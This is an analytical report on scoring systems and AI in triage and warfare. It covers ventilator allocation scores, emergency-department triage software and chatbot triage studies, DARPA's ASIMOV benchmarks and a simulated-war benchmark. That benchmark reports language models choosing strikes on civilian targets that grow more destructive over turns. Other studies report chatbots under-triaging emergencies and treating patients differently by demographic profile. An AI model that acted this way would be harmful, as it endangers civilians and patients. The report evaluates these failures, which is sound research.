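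Using a lottery as a remedy would have led to more deaths than using the score. Among the 244 patients on ventilators, the researchers simulated refusing the 30 with the worst scores. Eight of those 30 had survived in reality, while a lottery refused 23 survivors. With 140 refusals, the score refused 76 survivors and the lottery 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The lottery figures are slightly inconsistent, because the number of survivors refused at random should be proportional to the number of refusals, and 88 out of 140 implies about 19 out of 30, not 23. The score still refused fewer survivors, whichever figure is wrong. The lottery also didn't consistently save more people within any racial group.

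Some ethicists propose keeping the score but correcting it for disadvantage, or reserving some ventilators for people from poor areas. Reserving ventilators might have made little difference in Boston, where patients from socially vulnerable areas didn't get significantly lower priority than others.

### How the protocols changed

Massachusetts published its first guidelines on 7 April 2020 and revised them 13 days later. Advocates had objected that counting other illnesses would disadvantage people with disabilities and minority groups, who have more of these illnesses. The state replaced the list of illnesses with a doctor's estimate of whether the patient would otherwise live more than one year or more than five.

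The Boston data show no sign that the revision helped. Under the old rule, 8.6% of Black patients and 8.2% of others got the maximum points for long-term illness. Under the new rule, 20.4% and 15.2% did. The two rules were applied to different patients and neither gap was statistically significant, so the revision may not have made things worse. But it replaced a record of diagnoses with a doctor's prediction, which leaves more room for the personal bias that a points system is supposed to limit.

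In 2021, Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score meant to reduce the bias from creatinine, according to Herington and colleagues.

Many states also removed age from their protocols, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Removing it made the predictions worse. Restoring age would help some Black patients, who tend to become critically ill younger, but Hermsen and colleagues found that most of the overestimate of Black patients' risk remained. At the Chicago-area hospitals, 20.5% of Black patients' episodes on life support ended in death or a transfer to hospice. The predicted rate was 23.6% using SOFA alone and 22.7% using SOFA with age. States have to decide whether a more accurate forecast justifies using age, which many people think should not count.

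### The case for keeping a score

Defenders of scoring compare it with what hospitals would do otherwise, which is usually first come, first served. That practice ignores who is likely to survive and favours people who can reach a hospital quickly. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, note that poor transport, limited information or distrust of hospitals can delay disadvantaged patients until the ventilators are taken. A lottery avoids this problem but saves fewer lives than scoring could, even with a weak predictor.

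The other alternative is to let doctors decide case by case. A doctor can notice things a score omits, but may also be biased, and two doctors may treat the same patient differently. A written score applies the same rule to everyone, and outsiders can test it before anyone uses it. Researchers found SOFA's racial error because they could replay the score on the records of more than 100,000 patients. Nobody can replay a doctor's unaided judgment this way, so the lack of similar evidence against doctors doesn't show they are fairer.

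This is a good argument for using a score, but a weaker one for choosing SOFA, whose advantage over a lottery was less than 2% of patients in both Chicago and Rochester. Walsh and colleagues have built a more realistic simulation from the records of 2,365 New York City patients, with daily reassessment and a supply of ventilators that changes as patients arrive, recover and die. It also tests the assumption that everyone refused a ventilator dies, by assuming instead that 10% or 30% of the actual survivors would have lived without one. It compares eight rules, including a lottery and first come, first served, but not doctors' unaided judgment. The team plans to publish the results separately.

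## Triage software and language models in emergency care

Most hospitals never had to refuse anyone a ventilator, but emergency departments constantly rank patients to decide who is seen first. Nearly everyone will eventually see a doctor, and the danger is that someone with an unrecognized heart attack will wait behind people with sprained ankles.

### The Emergency Severity Index

More than 70% of large American hospitals sort patients with the **Emergency Severity Index** (ESI), according to *Mobile Decision Support Tool for Emergency Departments and Mass Casualty Incidents (EDIT)*. A triage nurse gives each patient a level from 1 (an immediate threat to life) to 5 (a minor illness or injury). The nurse assigns levels 1 and 2 based only on the patient's condition. For levels 3 to 5, the nurse also predicts how many hospital resources the patient will need, as *Accuracy of the Emergency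 Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index* explains. Patients at levels 1 and 2 get priority, those at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, and those at level 3 tend to have long waits.

A triage nurse has to decide quickly and with little information, so two nurses may assign the same patient different urgency levels. In a 1998 Boston study, nurses and a researcher chose the same level in 77% of cases and were one level apart in 22%. One possible reason for such differences, according to *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*, is that a first impression that a patient is stable can bias the nurse towards a less urgent level.

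Researchers usually judge a triage rating by what happened to the patient afterwards. They count level 1 or 2 as the right rating for anyone who died in hospital or went to intensive care. **Under-triage** is the share of these patients whom the nurse put at levels 3 to 5. **Over-triage** is the share of all other patients whom the nurse put at level 1 or 2. Nurses lean towards over-triage because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. Over-triage may be tolerable on a normal day, but it can overload a hospital after a disaster.

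### What it costs to lower the threshold

Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates each patient's risk of critical illness and flags everyone above a threshold as urgent. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 are real emergencies. The hospital lowers the threshold from a 10% risk to a 4% risk without hiring more staff. (All the figures are invented.)

| | 10% threshold | 4% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged as urgent | 100 | 200 |
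| Emergencies among them | 30 | 36 |
| Average wait if flagged | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average wait if not flagged | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |

Under-triage falls from 25% to 10%, as six more emergency patients move up the queue and see a doctor 54 minutes sooner. But 94 people who aren't emergencies also move up. The 900 patients whose status hasn't changed each wait six minutes longer, which adds up to 90 hours, or 15 hours for each extra emergency caught. Those 900 include 34 emergency patients, 30 of whom were already in the urgent queue.

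Whether a large benefit to six people justifies a small cost to 900 is a moral question, and the threshold implies an answer to it. Let *M* be the harm of missing an emergency and *F* the harm of a false alarm, including the harm to people further back in the queue. Flagging a patient with risk *p* is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. At the threshold *t* the two sides are equal, so

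*M* / *F* = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

Setting a threshold of 10% means treating a missed emergency as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and lowering it to 4% raises that ratio to 24.

### AI advice for nurses in three emergency departments

Taylor, Hinson and colleagues (2025) tested triage software on real patients for *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*. The software, called TriageGO, is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain how it works. It uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to predict three outcomes:

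- **Critical care** means death in hospital or admission to intensive care.
- **Emergency surgery** means an operation within 12 hours of the emergency department's decision on where to send the patient.
- **Hospital admission** means that the patient needs a hospital bed.

If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is above a threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, says whether they agree, and then assigns a level.

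Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system adopted the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch (83,404 visits in total) with the 180 days after it (91,244 visits).

| Level assigned by the nurse | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

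The median emergency department stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, even though the departments handled more patients. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 minutes of the reduction to the software. Critically ill patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). Nurses also became better at assigning urgent levels to patients who later died or went to intensive care.

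This last result is the most impressive because nurses caught a larger share of the critically ill while rating a smaller share of all patients as urgent. A hospital that only lowers its threshold catches more emergencies by flagging more people, as in the invented example. Unless the mix of patients changed, the nurses must have become better at telling critically ill patients from the rest.

*AI-enabled triage tool improves ED capacity, equity at Yale New Haven Health*, a Becker's Hospital Review page promoting a webinar, goes further and claims "safe reclassification of 18.7% of mid-acuity patients". But 18.7% is the relative fall in the share of visits at level 3. The patients before and after the launch were different people, so no one was reclassified. The study also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show that the lower ratings were safe.

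The software's developers have a financial interest in the results. Johns Hopkins University, Levin and Hinson are entitled to royalties, and both men work for Danaher, whose subsidiary Radiometer sells the software. Hospitals can profit too. Levin and colleagues report that revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million as visits increased. That gives a hospital a reason to prefer settings that move patients through quickly, whether or not they are best for patients.

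### Was it the software?

The 180 days before a launch and the 180 days after it fall in different halves of the year, so winter flu could make the software look better or worse than it is. Staggering the launches helps because the seasons then don't bias the comparison in the same direction at every site, but three sites are too few to rule out the problem.

It's also hard to separate the software's contribution from the nurses'. Taylor and colleagues grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the software's recommendations. Nurses who often agreed generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse than the software. The researchers point out that the first group may simply have been better at triage, so the result doesn't show that nurses should follow the software more.

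More accurate nurses can agree with triage software more often than less accurate ones even if none of them see its recommendations. Suppose patients are either urgent or not, the software is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the nurses'. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with it in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%. To measure the software's influence, hospitals would have to record each nurse's rating before showing the recommendation, then count how often the nurse changed the rating and how often the change was an improvement.

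A team at Mount Sinai in New York avoided this problem by keeping its model's predictions from the people providing care. Over two months in 2024, nurses predicted whether patients would need admission in 46,912 visits. They were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the model, and combining their answers with the model's was no better than using the model alone, epocrates reports. The nurses could answer only yes or no, which may have missed some of what they knew, according to Digital Health Insights. This design allowed a clean test of accuracy, but it couldn't show whether using the model would benefit patients. Admission is also a poor substitute for urgency. An elderly patient with a broken hip will almost certainly need a bed but may be able to wait for it, while someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment immediately and might go home the same day.

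Good triage can also distort the evidence used to judge it. Suppose 100 patients will need intensive care unless they get treatment early, and the nurse rates 80 of them as urgent. Early treatment keeps half of those 80 out of intensive care. The records show 60 intensive-care patients, 20 of whom the nurse missed, so under-triage appears to be 33% when it was really 20%. The 40 patients who avoided intensive care because they were treated early look like false alarms. The opposite error may also occur if doctors are more likely to send a patient to intensive care because the nurse chose an urgent level. Either effect could have distorted the improvement measured at Yale New Haven.

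A randomised trial would account for seasonal effects and differences between nurses, but such trials seem to be rare. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, included only six studies published between 2020 and 2025, which it describes as observational studies, cross-sectional evaluations and system-development trials.

Hospitals could test the software by switching it on and off for whole shifts chosen at random. Randomising individual patients would work less well because they share a queue. If the software moves one patient forward, somebody in the comparison group may wait longer, which exaggerates the benefit. Randomising shifts would also balance busy and quiet hours, which matters because the waiting time a threshold adds for each extra emergency caught depends on the queue. If the initial waits in the invented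 department were 20 and 130 minutes instead of 10 and 70, and the longer queue again delayed everyone equally, each extra emergency caught would add a total of 27.5 hours to other patients' waits instead of 15. If the waiting room were empty, it would add no waiting time.

Even a well-run trial could miss harm to a small group. At Yale New Haven, more young patients received low-urgency levels after the launch, and chest pain became more common at those levels. Most young people with chest pain aren't having a heart attack, so this probably saved time. But if nurses began to miss the few who were, the overall figures could still improve. Suppose under-triage falls from 20% to 14% among 900 emergency patients and rises from 20% to 34% among another 100. A hospital that checked only the total would see under-triage fall from 20% to 16%.

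According to the webinar page, the software detected severe illness more accurately, especially in marginalised groups. Hinson, Levin and colleagues (2025) published a separate analysis of equity in the same departments. This is the right kind of check, but the groups most at risk from a particular change may be defined by age and symptoms instead of race or income.

### Language models on written cases

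Language models can read the free text in which nurses and patients describe a problem, and researchers have tested them mostly on written records and invented cases. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) reports an early study at the University of California, San Francisco, that drew on records of 251,000 emergency visits and found GPT-4, since superseded, as good as a physician at prioritising patients. The study treated the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level in each patient's record as the correct answer, so if the original nurse had chosen the wrong level, a model's correct answer could be counted as an error.

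Exact agreement with the correct level is also a poor measure of safety. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, describes a test in which a language model chose the correct ESI level in 56% of cases, compared with 59% for humans. The model under-triaged only 2% of cases. If both figures cover the same cases, it must have over-triaged about 42%. INFORMS notes that a false alarm may lead to additional tests, but it also delays other patients when the waiting room is full.

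The *TRIAGE* benchmark (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) tests how language models triage patients in disasters rather than on ordinary shifts. The models sorted 87 patient descriptions into four groups: minor injuries, serious injuries that can wait, injuries that need immediate treatment, and patients who are dead or unlikely to survive. The correct answers came from training materials for medical staff. These materials follow established protocols, so the benchmark tests whether models can apply rules. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, all now superseded. All except Mistral 7B consistently beat random guessing, even with prompts designed to make them misbehave.

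Telling the models to follow an ethical theory often made them less accurate. Even utilitarian instructions lowered the scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral, although disaster triage already aims to save as many people as possible. This suggests that the instructions themselves interfered with the task. Lower scores under duty-based instructions could also reflect a disagreement between the theory and the protocol, for example about giving up on a dying patient.

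Kirch and colleagues also separated "overcaring" errors, which give a patient too many resources, from "undercaring" errors, which give too few. The GPT and Claude models mostly made overcaring errors, while the Mistral and Mixtral models mostly made undercaring errors, which the researchers consider arguably more serious. Undercaring is usually worse for a single patient, but in a disaster, giving one patient too much care can leave too little for another. If a surgeon spends an hour on someone with minor injuries, for example, someone else may die.

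### When a chatbot gives the advice

Consumer chatbots advise patients before a nurse sees them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and reported within weeks that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It apparently ran on GPT-5 mini at the time, which OpenAI has since superseded. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results or vital signs and one without. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately. They ran each version 16 times with different details about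 the patient, which gave 960 answers.

News outlets reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, a figure based on only two scenarios. In one, a patient with asthma was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times, and ChatGPT Health chose too low a triage level in 28 of 32 answers. In the other, a patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and it chose too low a level in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested four classic emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and it got all 128 answers right. Across all six scenarios, the under-triage rate was 17%. Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of real emergencies that the chatbot under-triages, because that depends on how often users have each condition.

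ChatGPT Health also often recommended more urgent care than was needed. When the right answer was to stay at home and the message contained no test results, it did so 95% of the time.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the original study's method in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Under the original prompt, the chatbot had to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the answer format. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

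| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level, all 60 cases | Under-triage, asthma and ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled. In free text, the models tended to advise the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms to check their glucose and ketones, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were also the judges that converted each free-text answer to a letter, and they often scored this advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All the free-text errors on these emergencies were of this kind.

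Free-text answers don't always score worse than multiple-choice ones. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that they can't tell exactly how much of the difference comes from the advice and how much from the scoring, because the models generated new answers each time. Their results still show that an under-triage rate measured in one format isn't a stable property of a model.

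They also found disagreement about the correct answer. The physician who checked the scoring didn't think the asthma patient necessarily belonged in the emergency department. The patient did belong there under Ramaswamy and colleagues' guidelines, because the version of the case with test results showed signs of impending respiratory failure. The original label seems right for that version, but the version without those results had the same label even though it is much less clear.

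OpenEvidence, a platform built for doctors, may do better. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested it in a similar way in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* and, as the title indicates, found that it leaned towards caution. Caution is easier to accept when a doctor can overrule it than when a worried parent acts on it and goes to a crowded hospital.

A fairer test would let chatbots ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance. If a chatbot asked the diabetic patient for a ketone reading, the script would supply one, and the researchers would score the recommendation that followed.

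### Changing only the description of the patient

Researchers can test whether a model treats some groups differently by giving it the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's demographic details. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models, all now at least a generation old, 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient profiles, and collected 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* in Becker's Hospital Review. The models sometimes recommended a different priority, tests or treatment when only the profile changed. For some LGBTQIA+ profiles, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as the cases called for.

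Small tests can easily miss such differences. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 19 of 112 urgent cases when the prompt described the patient as Black and 16 of 112 when it didn't mention race. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.51 to 7.53) was consistent with Black patients having anywhere from about half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage. No prompt described a patient as white, so the study didn't compare Black patients with white patients directly.

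Other details had clearer effects. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when the message included a statement playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. In one scenario, a patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. The chatbot displayed its crisis alert in all 16 runs that described only the symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 runs that also included test results and vital signs. An average would hide both failures, as it did with lung problems, which the chatbot under-triaged 87.5% of the time, compared with 9% across all cases with a single correct level.

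Some changes in a recommendation are medically justified. A patient who sleeps outdoors may need a hospital bed to recover from an infection that someone else could treat at home. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences a good doctor would take into account before they can count the rest as bias. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says that Omar's team plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and try models in hospitals, where the patient's circumstances would come up in conversation instead of as a label.

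## Military ethics benchmarks: DARPA's ASIMOV programme and a simulated war

Armies have written law on what they may attack, while experts in triage often disagree about the order in which patients should be treated. This makes military software easier to grade with a rule test than triage, but only for one of the law's two main rules.

### Distinction, proportionality and the missing number

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes both rules from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts both rules.

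**Distinction** means that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. The law has no category for "dual-use" objects, as bridges, ports and power stations are often called. A bridge is a civilian object unless it meets both conditions.

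This lets a tester grade the software. Lawyers can label each described target as lawful or unlawful, and the tester can count how often the software picks an unlawful one. The lawyers may disagree about a particular target, such as a bridge, but whether it is lawful is still a yes-or-no question.

**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose a lorry full of shells is parked beside a block of flats, and destroying it would probably kill four residents. Many commanders would attack if the shells were on their way to guns that will bombard a town tonight, but four deaths would look excessive if the shells were going to a depot that already holds thousands.

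To turn this into a calculation, an engineer could let *C* be the expected civilian deaths and *A* the military advantage, and forbid the attack whenever

*C* > *k* × *A*.

With an advantage of 2, a *k* of 3 permits the strike on the lorry (4 is less than 6) and a *k* of 1 forbids it. But the treaty gives neither a value for *k* nor a unit for *A*, and two conscientious commanders could choose different values. The outcome doesn't determine whether the strike was proportionate either, because the legal test is based on what the attacker expected, so a disproportionate attack remains disproportionate even if the residents all happen to be out.

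American forces have also used estimates of civilian deaths to decide who must approve a strike. Drinkall cites two examples from the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who worked from leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35. These thresholds did not determine whether a strike was lawful, because even one expected civilian death can be excessive if the strike would achieve almost nothing.

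### Arkin's ethical governor

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the best-known early design for a weapon that checks such rules. His "ethical governor" is a program between a robot's planning software and its weapon. It blocks any attack that the laws of war prohibit or that the robot's orders don't call for. If an attack passes, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.

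Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in simulated drone missions. In one, the governor blocked an attack on enemy fighters because they had gathered in a cemetery. This shows that software can apply a prohibition once somebody has written it down, but the simulation supplied the identities of the targets and their surroundings, and identifying them is usually the hard part of distinction. For proportionality, somebody had to decide in advance how much civilian damage each kind of target would justify, and the governor could only enforce that limit.

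### What US policy requires of testing

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for instructions. Testers must check the weapon again after significant changes to its software. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment.

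The directive sets out what testers must establish but doesn't include a pass mark for ethical decisions. It doesn't specify how many wrong targets in a thousand would be too many, or how hard the test scenarios should be. Because it covers weapons, a language model that only proposes targets to a headquarters probably falls outside it.

### ASIMOV: grading the scenario as well as the weapon

*Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) describes a two-year effort to build ethics benchmarks for autonomous weapons. DARPA, the agency behind In the Moment, invited proposals for the programme in January 2024. The programme does not build weapons or software to control them.

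A benchmark would measure both the ethical difficulty of a scenario and a weapon's readiness to act in it. Measuring both makes sense because a drone that never hits a civilian in an empty desert may be less ready for war than one that makes a few mistakes in a crowded town, even though its success rate is higher. DARPA wanted readiness expressed in levels, like the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is.

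Contractors had to start from the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI and break each one down until they reached something a tester could observe. The solicitation gives these examples:

| Principle | Attribute | What a tester would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Exercising care | Operators and weapon took due care for the situation |
| Equitable | Minimising bias | Developers took deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias |
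| Traceable | Transparent method | Developers used methods and data that others can audit |
| Reliable | Testing for safety, security and effectiveness | The design allows people to disengage or switch off a weapon that misbehaves |
| Governable | Fulfilling its function | The design allows the weapon to detect and avoid unintended consequences |

Two of the five concern what the developers did, which no simulated battle could reveal. None of the five mentions distinction or proportionality. Those come in at the next level down, where DARPA lists what a benchmark might record during an attack, such as how accurately the weapon identified the target, how much civilian damage it estimated, whether it checked the list of forbidden targets, and whether it could have attacked something else.

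Some of this information exists only inside the software, so DARPA asked for "test ports" that would let testers read intermediate steps as well as the final decision. This could reveal when a weapon complies by luck, such as when a drone spares a hospital only because it mistook the building for one already destroyed.

The testing is virtual. Each contractor builds a simulator that generates scenes as infrared cameras, lasers and radar would record them, and a weapon's software searches these scenes for targets on the ground. The scenarios get harder as the programme goes on, with degraded communications, changing rules of engagement, enemy deception and civilians close to the target. DARPA says it wants to measure how weapons reason about such situations, not how well they recognise objects. Testing reasoning separately helps to locate a fault, but a weapon that reasons perfectly could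 still kill children if its software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier.

### Can a benchmark pass its own test?

DARPA set out three measures for judging the benchmarks:

- **Coverage** is the share of scenarios that the benchmark can score. If it handles 800 out of 1,000, coverage is 80%. The targets were 80% in the first year and 95% in the second.
- **Repeatability** is how often it gives the same score to slightly different versions of a scenario. If 30 of 50 versions get the same score, repeatability is 60%. The targets were 68% and 95%.
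- **Compactness** is how far contractors can cut the number of inputs without losing much coverage. Going from 100 inputs to 40 gives 2.5. DARPA left this target open.

A benchmark could do well on all three and still be wrong about ethics. For example, one that rated every weapon at level 5 in every scenario would have perfect repeatability as the worked example calculates it. Elsewhere, DARPA defines repeatability as how often the benchmark returns the "correct" level, which would rule this out. But that definition requires knowing the correct level, and in a proportionality case that means first settling the dispute about *k*.

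Small changes to a scenario should sometimes change the score. Switching from an infrared camera to radar shouldn't affect how ethically difficult an attack is, but a child entering the scene should. Contractors who are paid to reach 95% repeatability need to decide which changes count as minor.

DARPA also calls obedience to the commander's intent a key part of the programme. This is usually compatible with the law, but the cases where the two conflict are more interesting. If a commander wants a convoy destroyed and the weapon holds fire because refugees have joined the convoy, a benchmark has to rank one value above the other. The solicitation includes orders that create dilemmas under the laws of war, but only in the second year.

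When DARPA (2024) announced the seven contractors that December, programme manager T. J. Klausutis said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The seven are CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab make weapons, so they have an interest in how strict the benchmark is. A government team is supposed to evaluate the contractors' work independently, and a separate group advises on ethical, legal and social questions.

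### What the contractors have published

Kitware (2024) said its $3.9 million contract would fund a "formal, computational decomposition" of military values into observable behaviour, tested in hundreds of synthetic scenarios. UNSW leads a project called "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The project's leader, Deane-Peter Baker, wants to move from general debate about autonomous weapons to evaluating whether a particular system is ready, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*.

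These are plans. DARPA promised that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone, but the programme's web page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists no results or released benchmark. If both phases ran for their full length from December 2024, they would finish around the end of 2026, so the tools may still be released.

In a UNSW paper, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) ask how a simulator should combine several ethical scores into one without consulting a person each time. They acknowledge funding from the US Defense Department but don't name ASIMOV. They assume that a way to measure each ethical attribute already exists, and leave indicators for proportionality to future work.

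Their example compares two scenarios in which an autonomous weapon might operate. Each scenario has two average scores, one for force protection and one for proportionality. Force protection stands for the military advantage of attacking, and a higher proportionality score means an attack is more likely to be permissible. The overall score is a weighted average of the two, and a higher score means the scenario is more suitable for the weapon.

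| | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 (scores 15 and 4) | Scenario 2 (scores 8 and 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on how scores vary | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Equal, from a variant of that method | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.50** | 9.00 |
| Including an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |

Scenario 1 is preferred if force protection gets more than about 46% of the weight, so the choice of weighting method determines where the weapon would be used. Akay and colleagues reasonably conclude that human judgment is important, but the third method uses it oddly. An expert guesses how each attribute's variation will divide between the two scenarios, and an attribute gets more weight the further the simulation's result is from that guess. Proportionality got 93% of the weight because the expert expected a split of 10 to 90 and the simulation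 gave 20 to 80. If the expert had guessed 20 to 80, proportionality would have had no weight.

All three methods give more weight to attributes that vary more between scenarios, regardless of how much those attributes matter. Akay and colleagues say that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should get less weight because they don't help to tell the scenarios apart. This is reasonable for ranking scenarios but fails for deciding whether to attack at all, and the paper suggests that an autonomous weapon could use the same method to decide whether to fire. A weighted average also lets enough military advantage make up for a very bad proportionality score, whereas the law forbids an attack that fails the proportionality test, however useful it would be.

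### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall's benchmark is public and has results. It tests language models by having them run a simulated war. Several companies now supply such models to the US military for planning.

In each simulation, six invented countries react to a surprise attack by one of them, Oceana, on its neighbour Eastland. The same language model plays all six countries. Over 14 turns, each country picks up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30, besides any messages it sends. Fifteen of the actions are strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets, and the rest are diplomacy, patrols, sanctions and the like. After every turn, the model also writes a summary of the consequences, which the countries read before they choose again.

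Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all now superseded, 30 times each. For each model, ten runs were set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with nothing else changed.

The **civilian target rate** (CTR) is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation:

CTR = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*_R) / *R*,

where *C* is the number of civilian strikes in each simulation and *R* is the number of simulations. The **dual-use target rate** (DTR) is the same average for dual-use strikes. Three simulations with 0, 0 and 6 civilian strikes have a CTR of 2. They also have a breach rate of 33%, which is the share of simulations with at least one civilian strike.

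For harm, Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target a **simulated non-combatant casualty value** (SNCV), from 5 deaths for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. A model's mean SNCV is the total value of these strikes divided by their number:

Mean SNCV = (SNCV₁ + … + SNCVₙ) / *n*.

A fourth measure, the maximum SNCV, takes the worst strike in each simulation and averages those.

| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
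|---|---|---|---|
| Breach rate | 16.7% | About 33% | 66.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 0% | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 | 12.7% | 16.0% | 47.3% |
| Mean SNCV, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Mean SNCV, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |

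Llama 3.1 was the most prone to attack civilians. Its breach rate was significantly higher than the other two models', but for the number of civilian strikes, only its difference from Gemini 2.5 was statistically significant. The models barely differed on dual-use targets. Region mattered much less than the choice of model and had no detectable effect on civilian strikes, though Gemini 2.5 ordered 82% more strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

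The civilian strikes were concentrated in certain simulations, which the overall averages don't show. Gemini 2.5's 27 strikes all fell in 5 of its 30 simulations, an average of 5.4 in each. Llama 3.1 averaged about 5.2 in the 20 simulations where it struck civilians, and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5. So the models differed mainly in how often they started attacking civilians, rather than in how many strikes they made once they had started. The strikes may have clustered because the countries retaliated or copied one another, since they all read the same history and ran on the same model.

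All three models became more destructive as the war went on, with the mean SNCV across models rising from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall sees this as a warning about using language models for multi-step planning, and a test that used each question only once would have missed it. But the prompt also stated every day that the war would last 14 days, and a country that knows the war is about to end has less reason to fear retaliation. Running the simulation again with the end date hidden would show how much of the rise comes from knowing it.

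### How the menu and the casualty values shape the results

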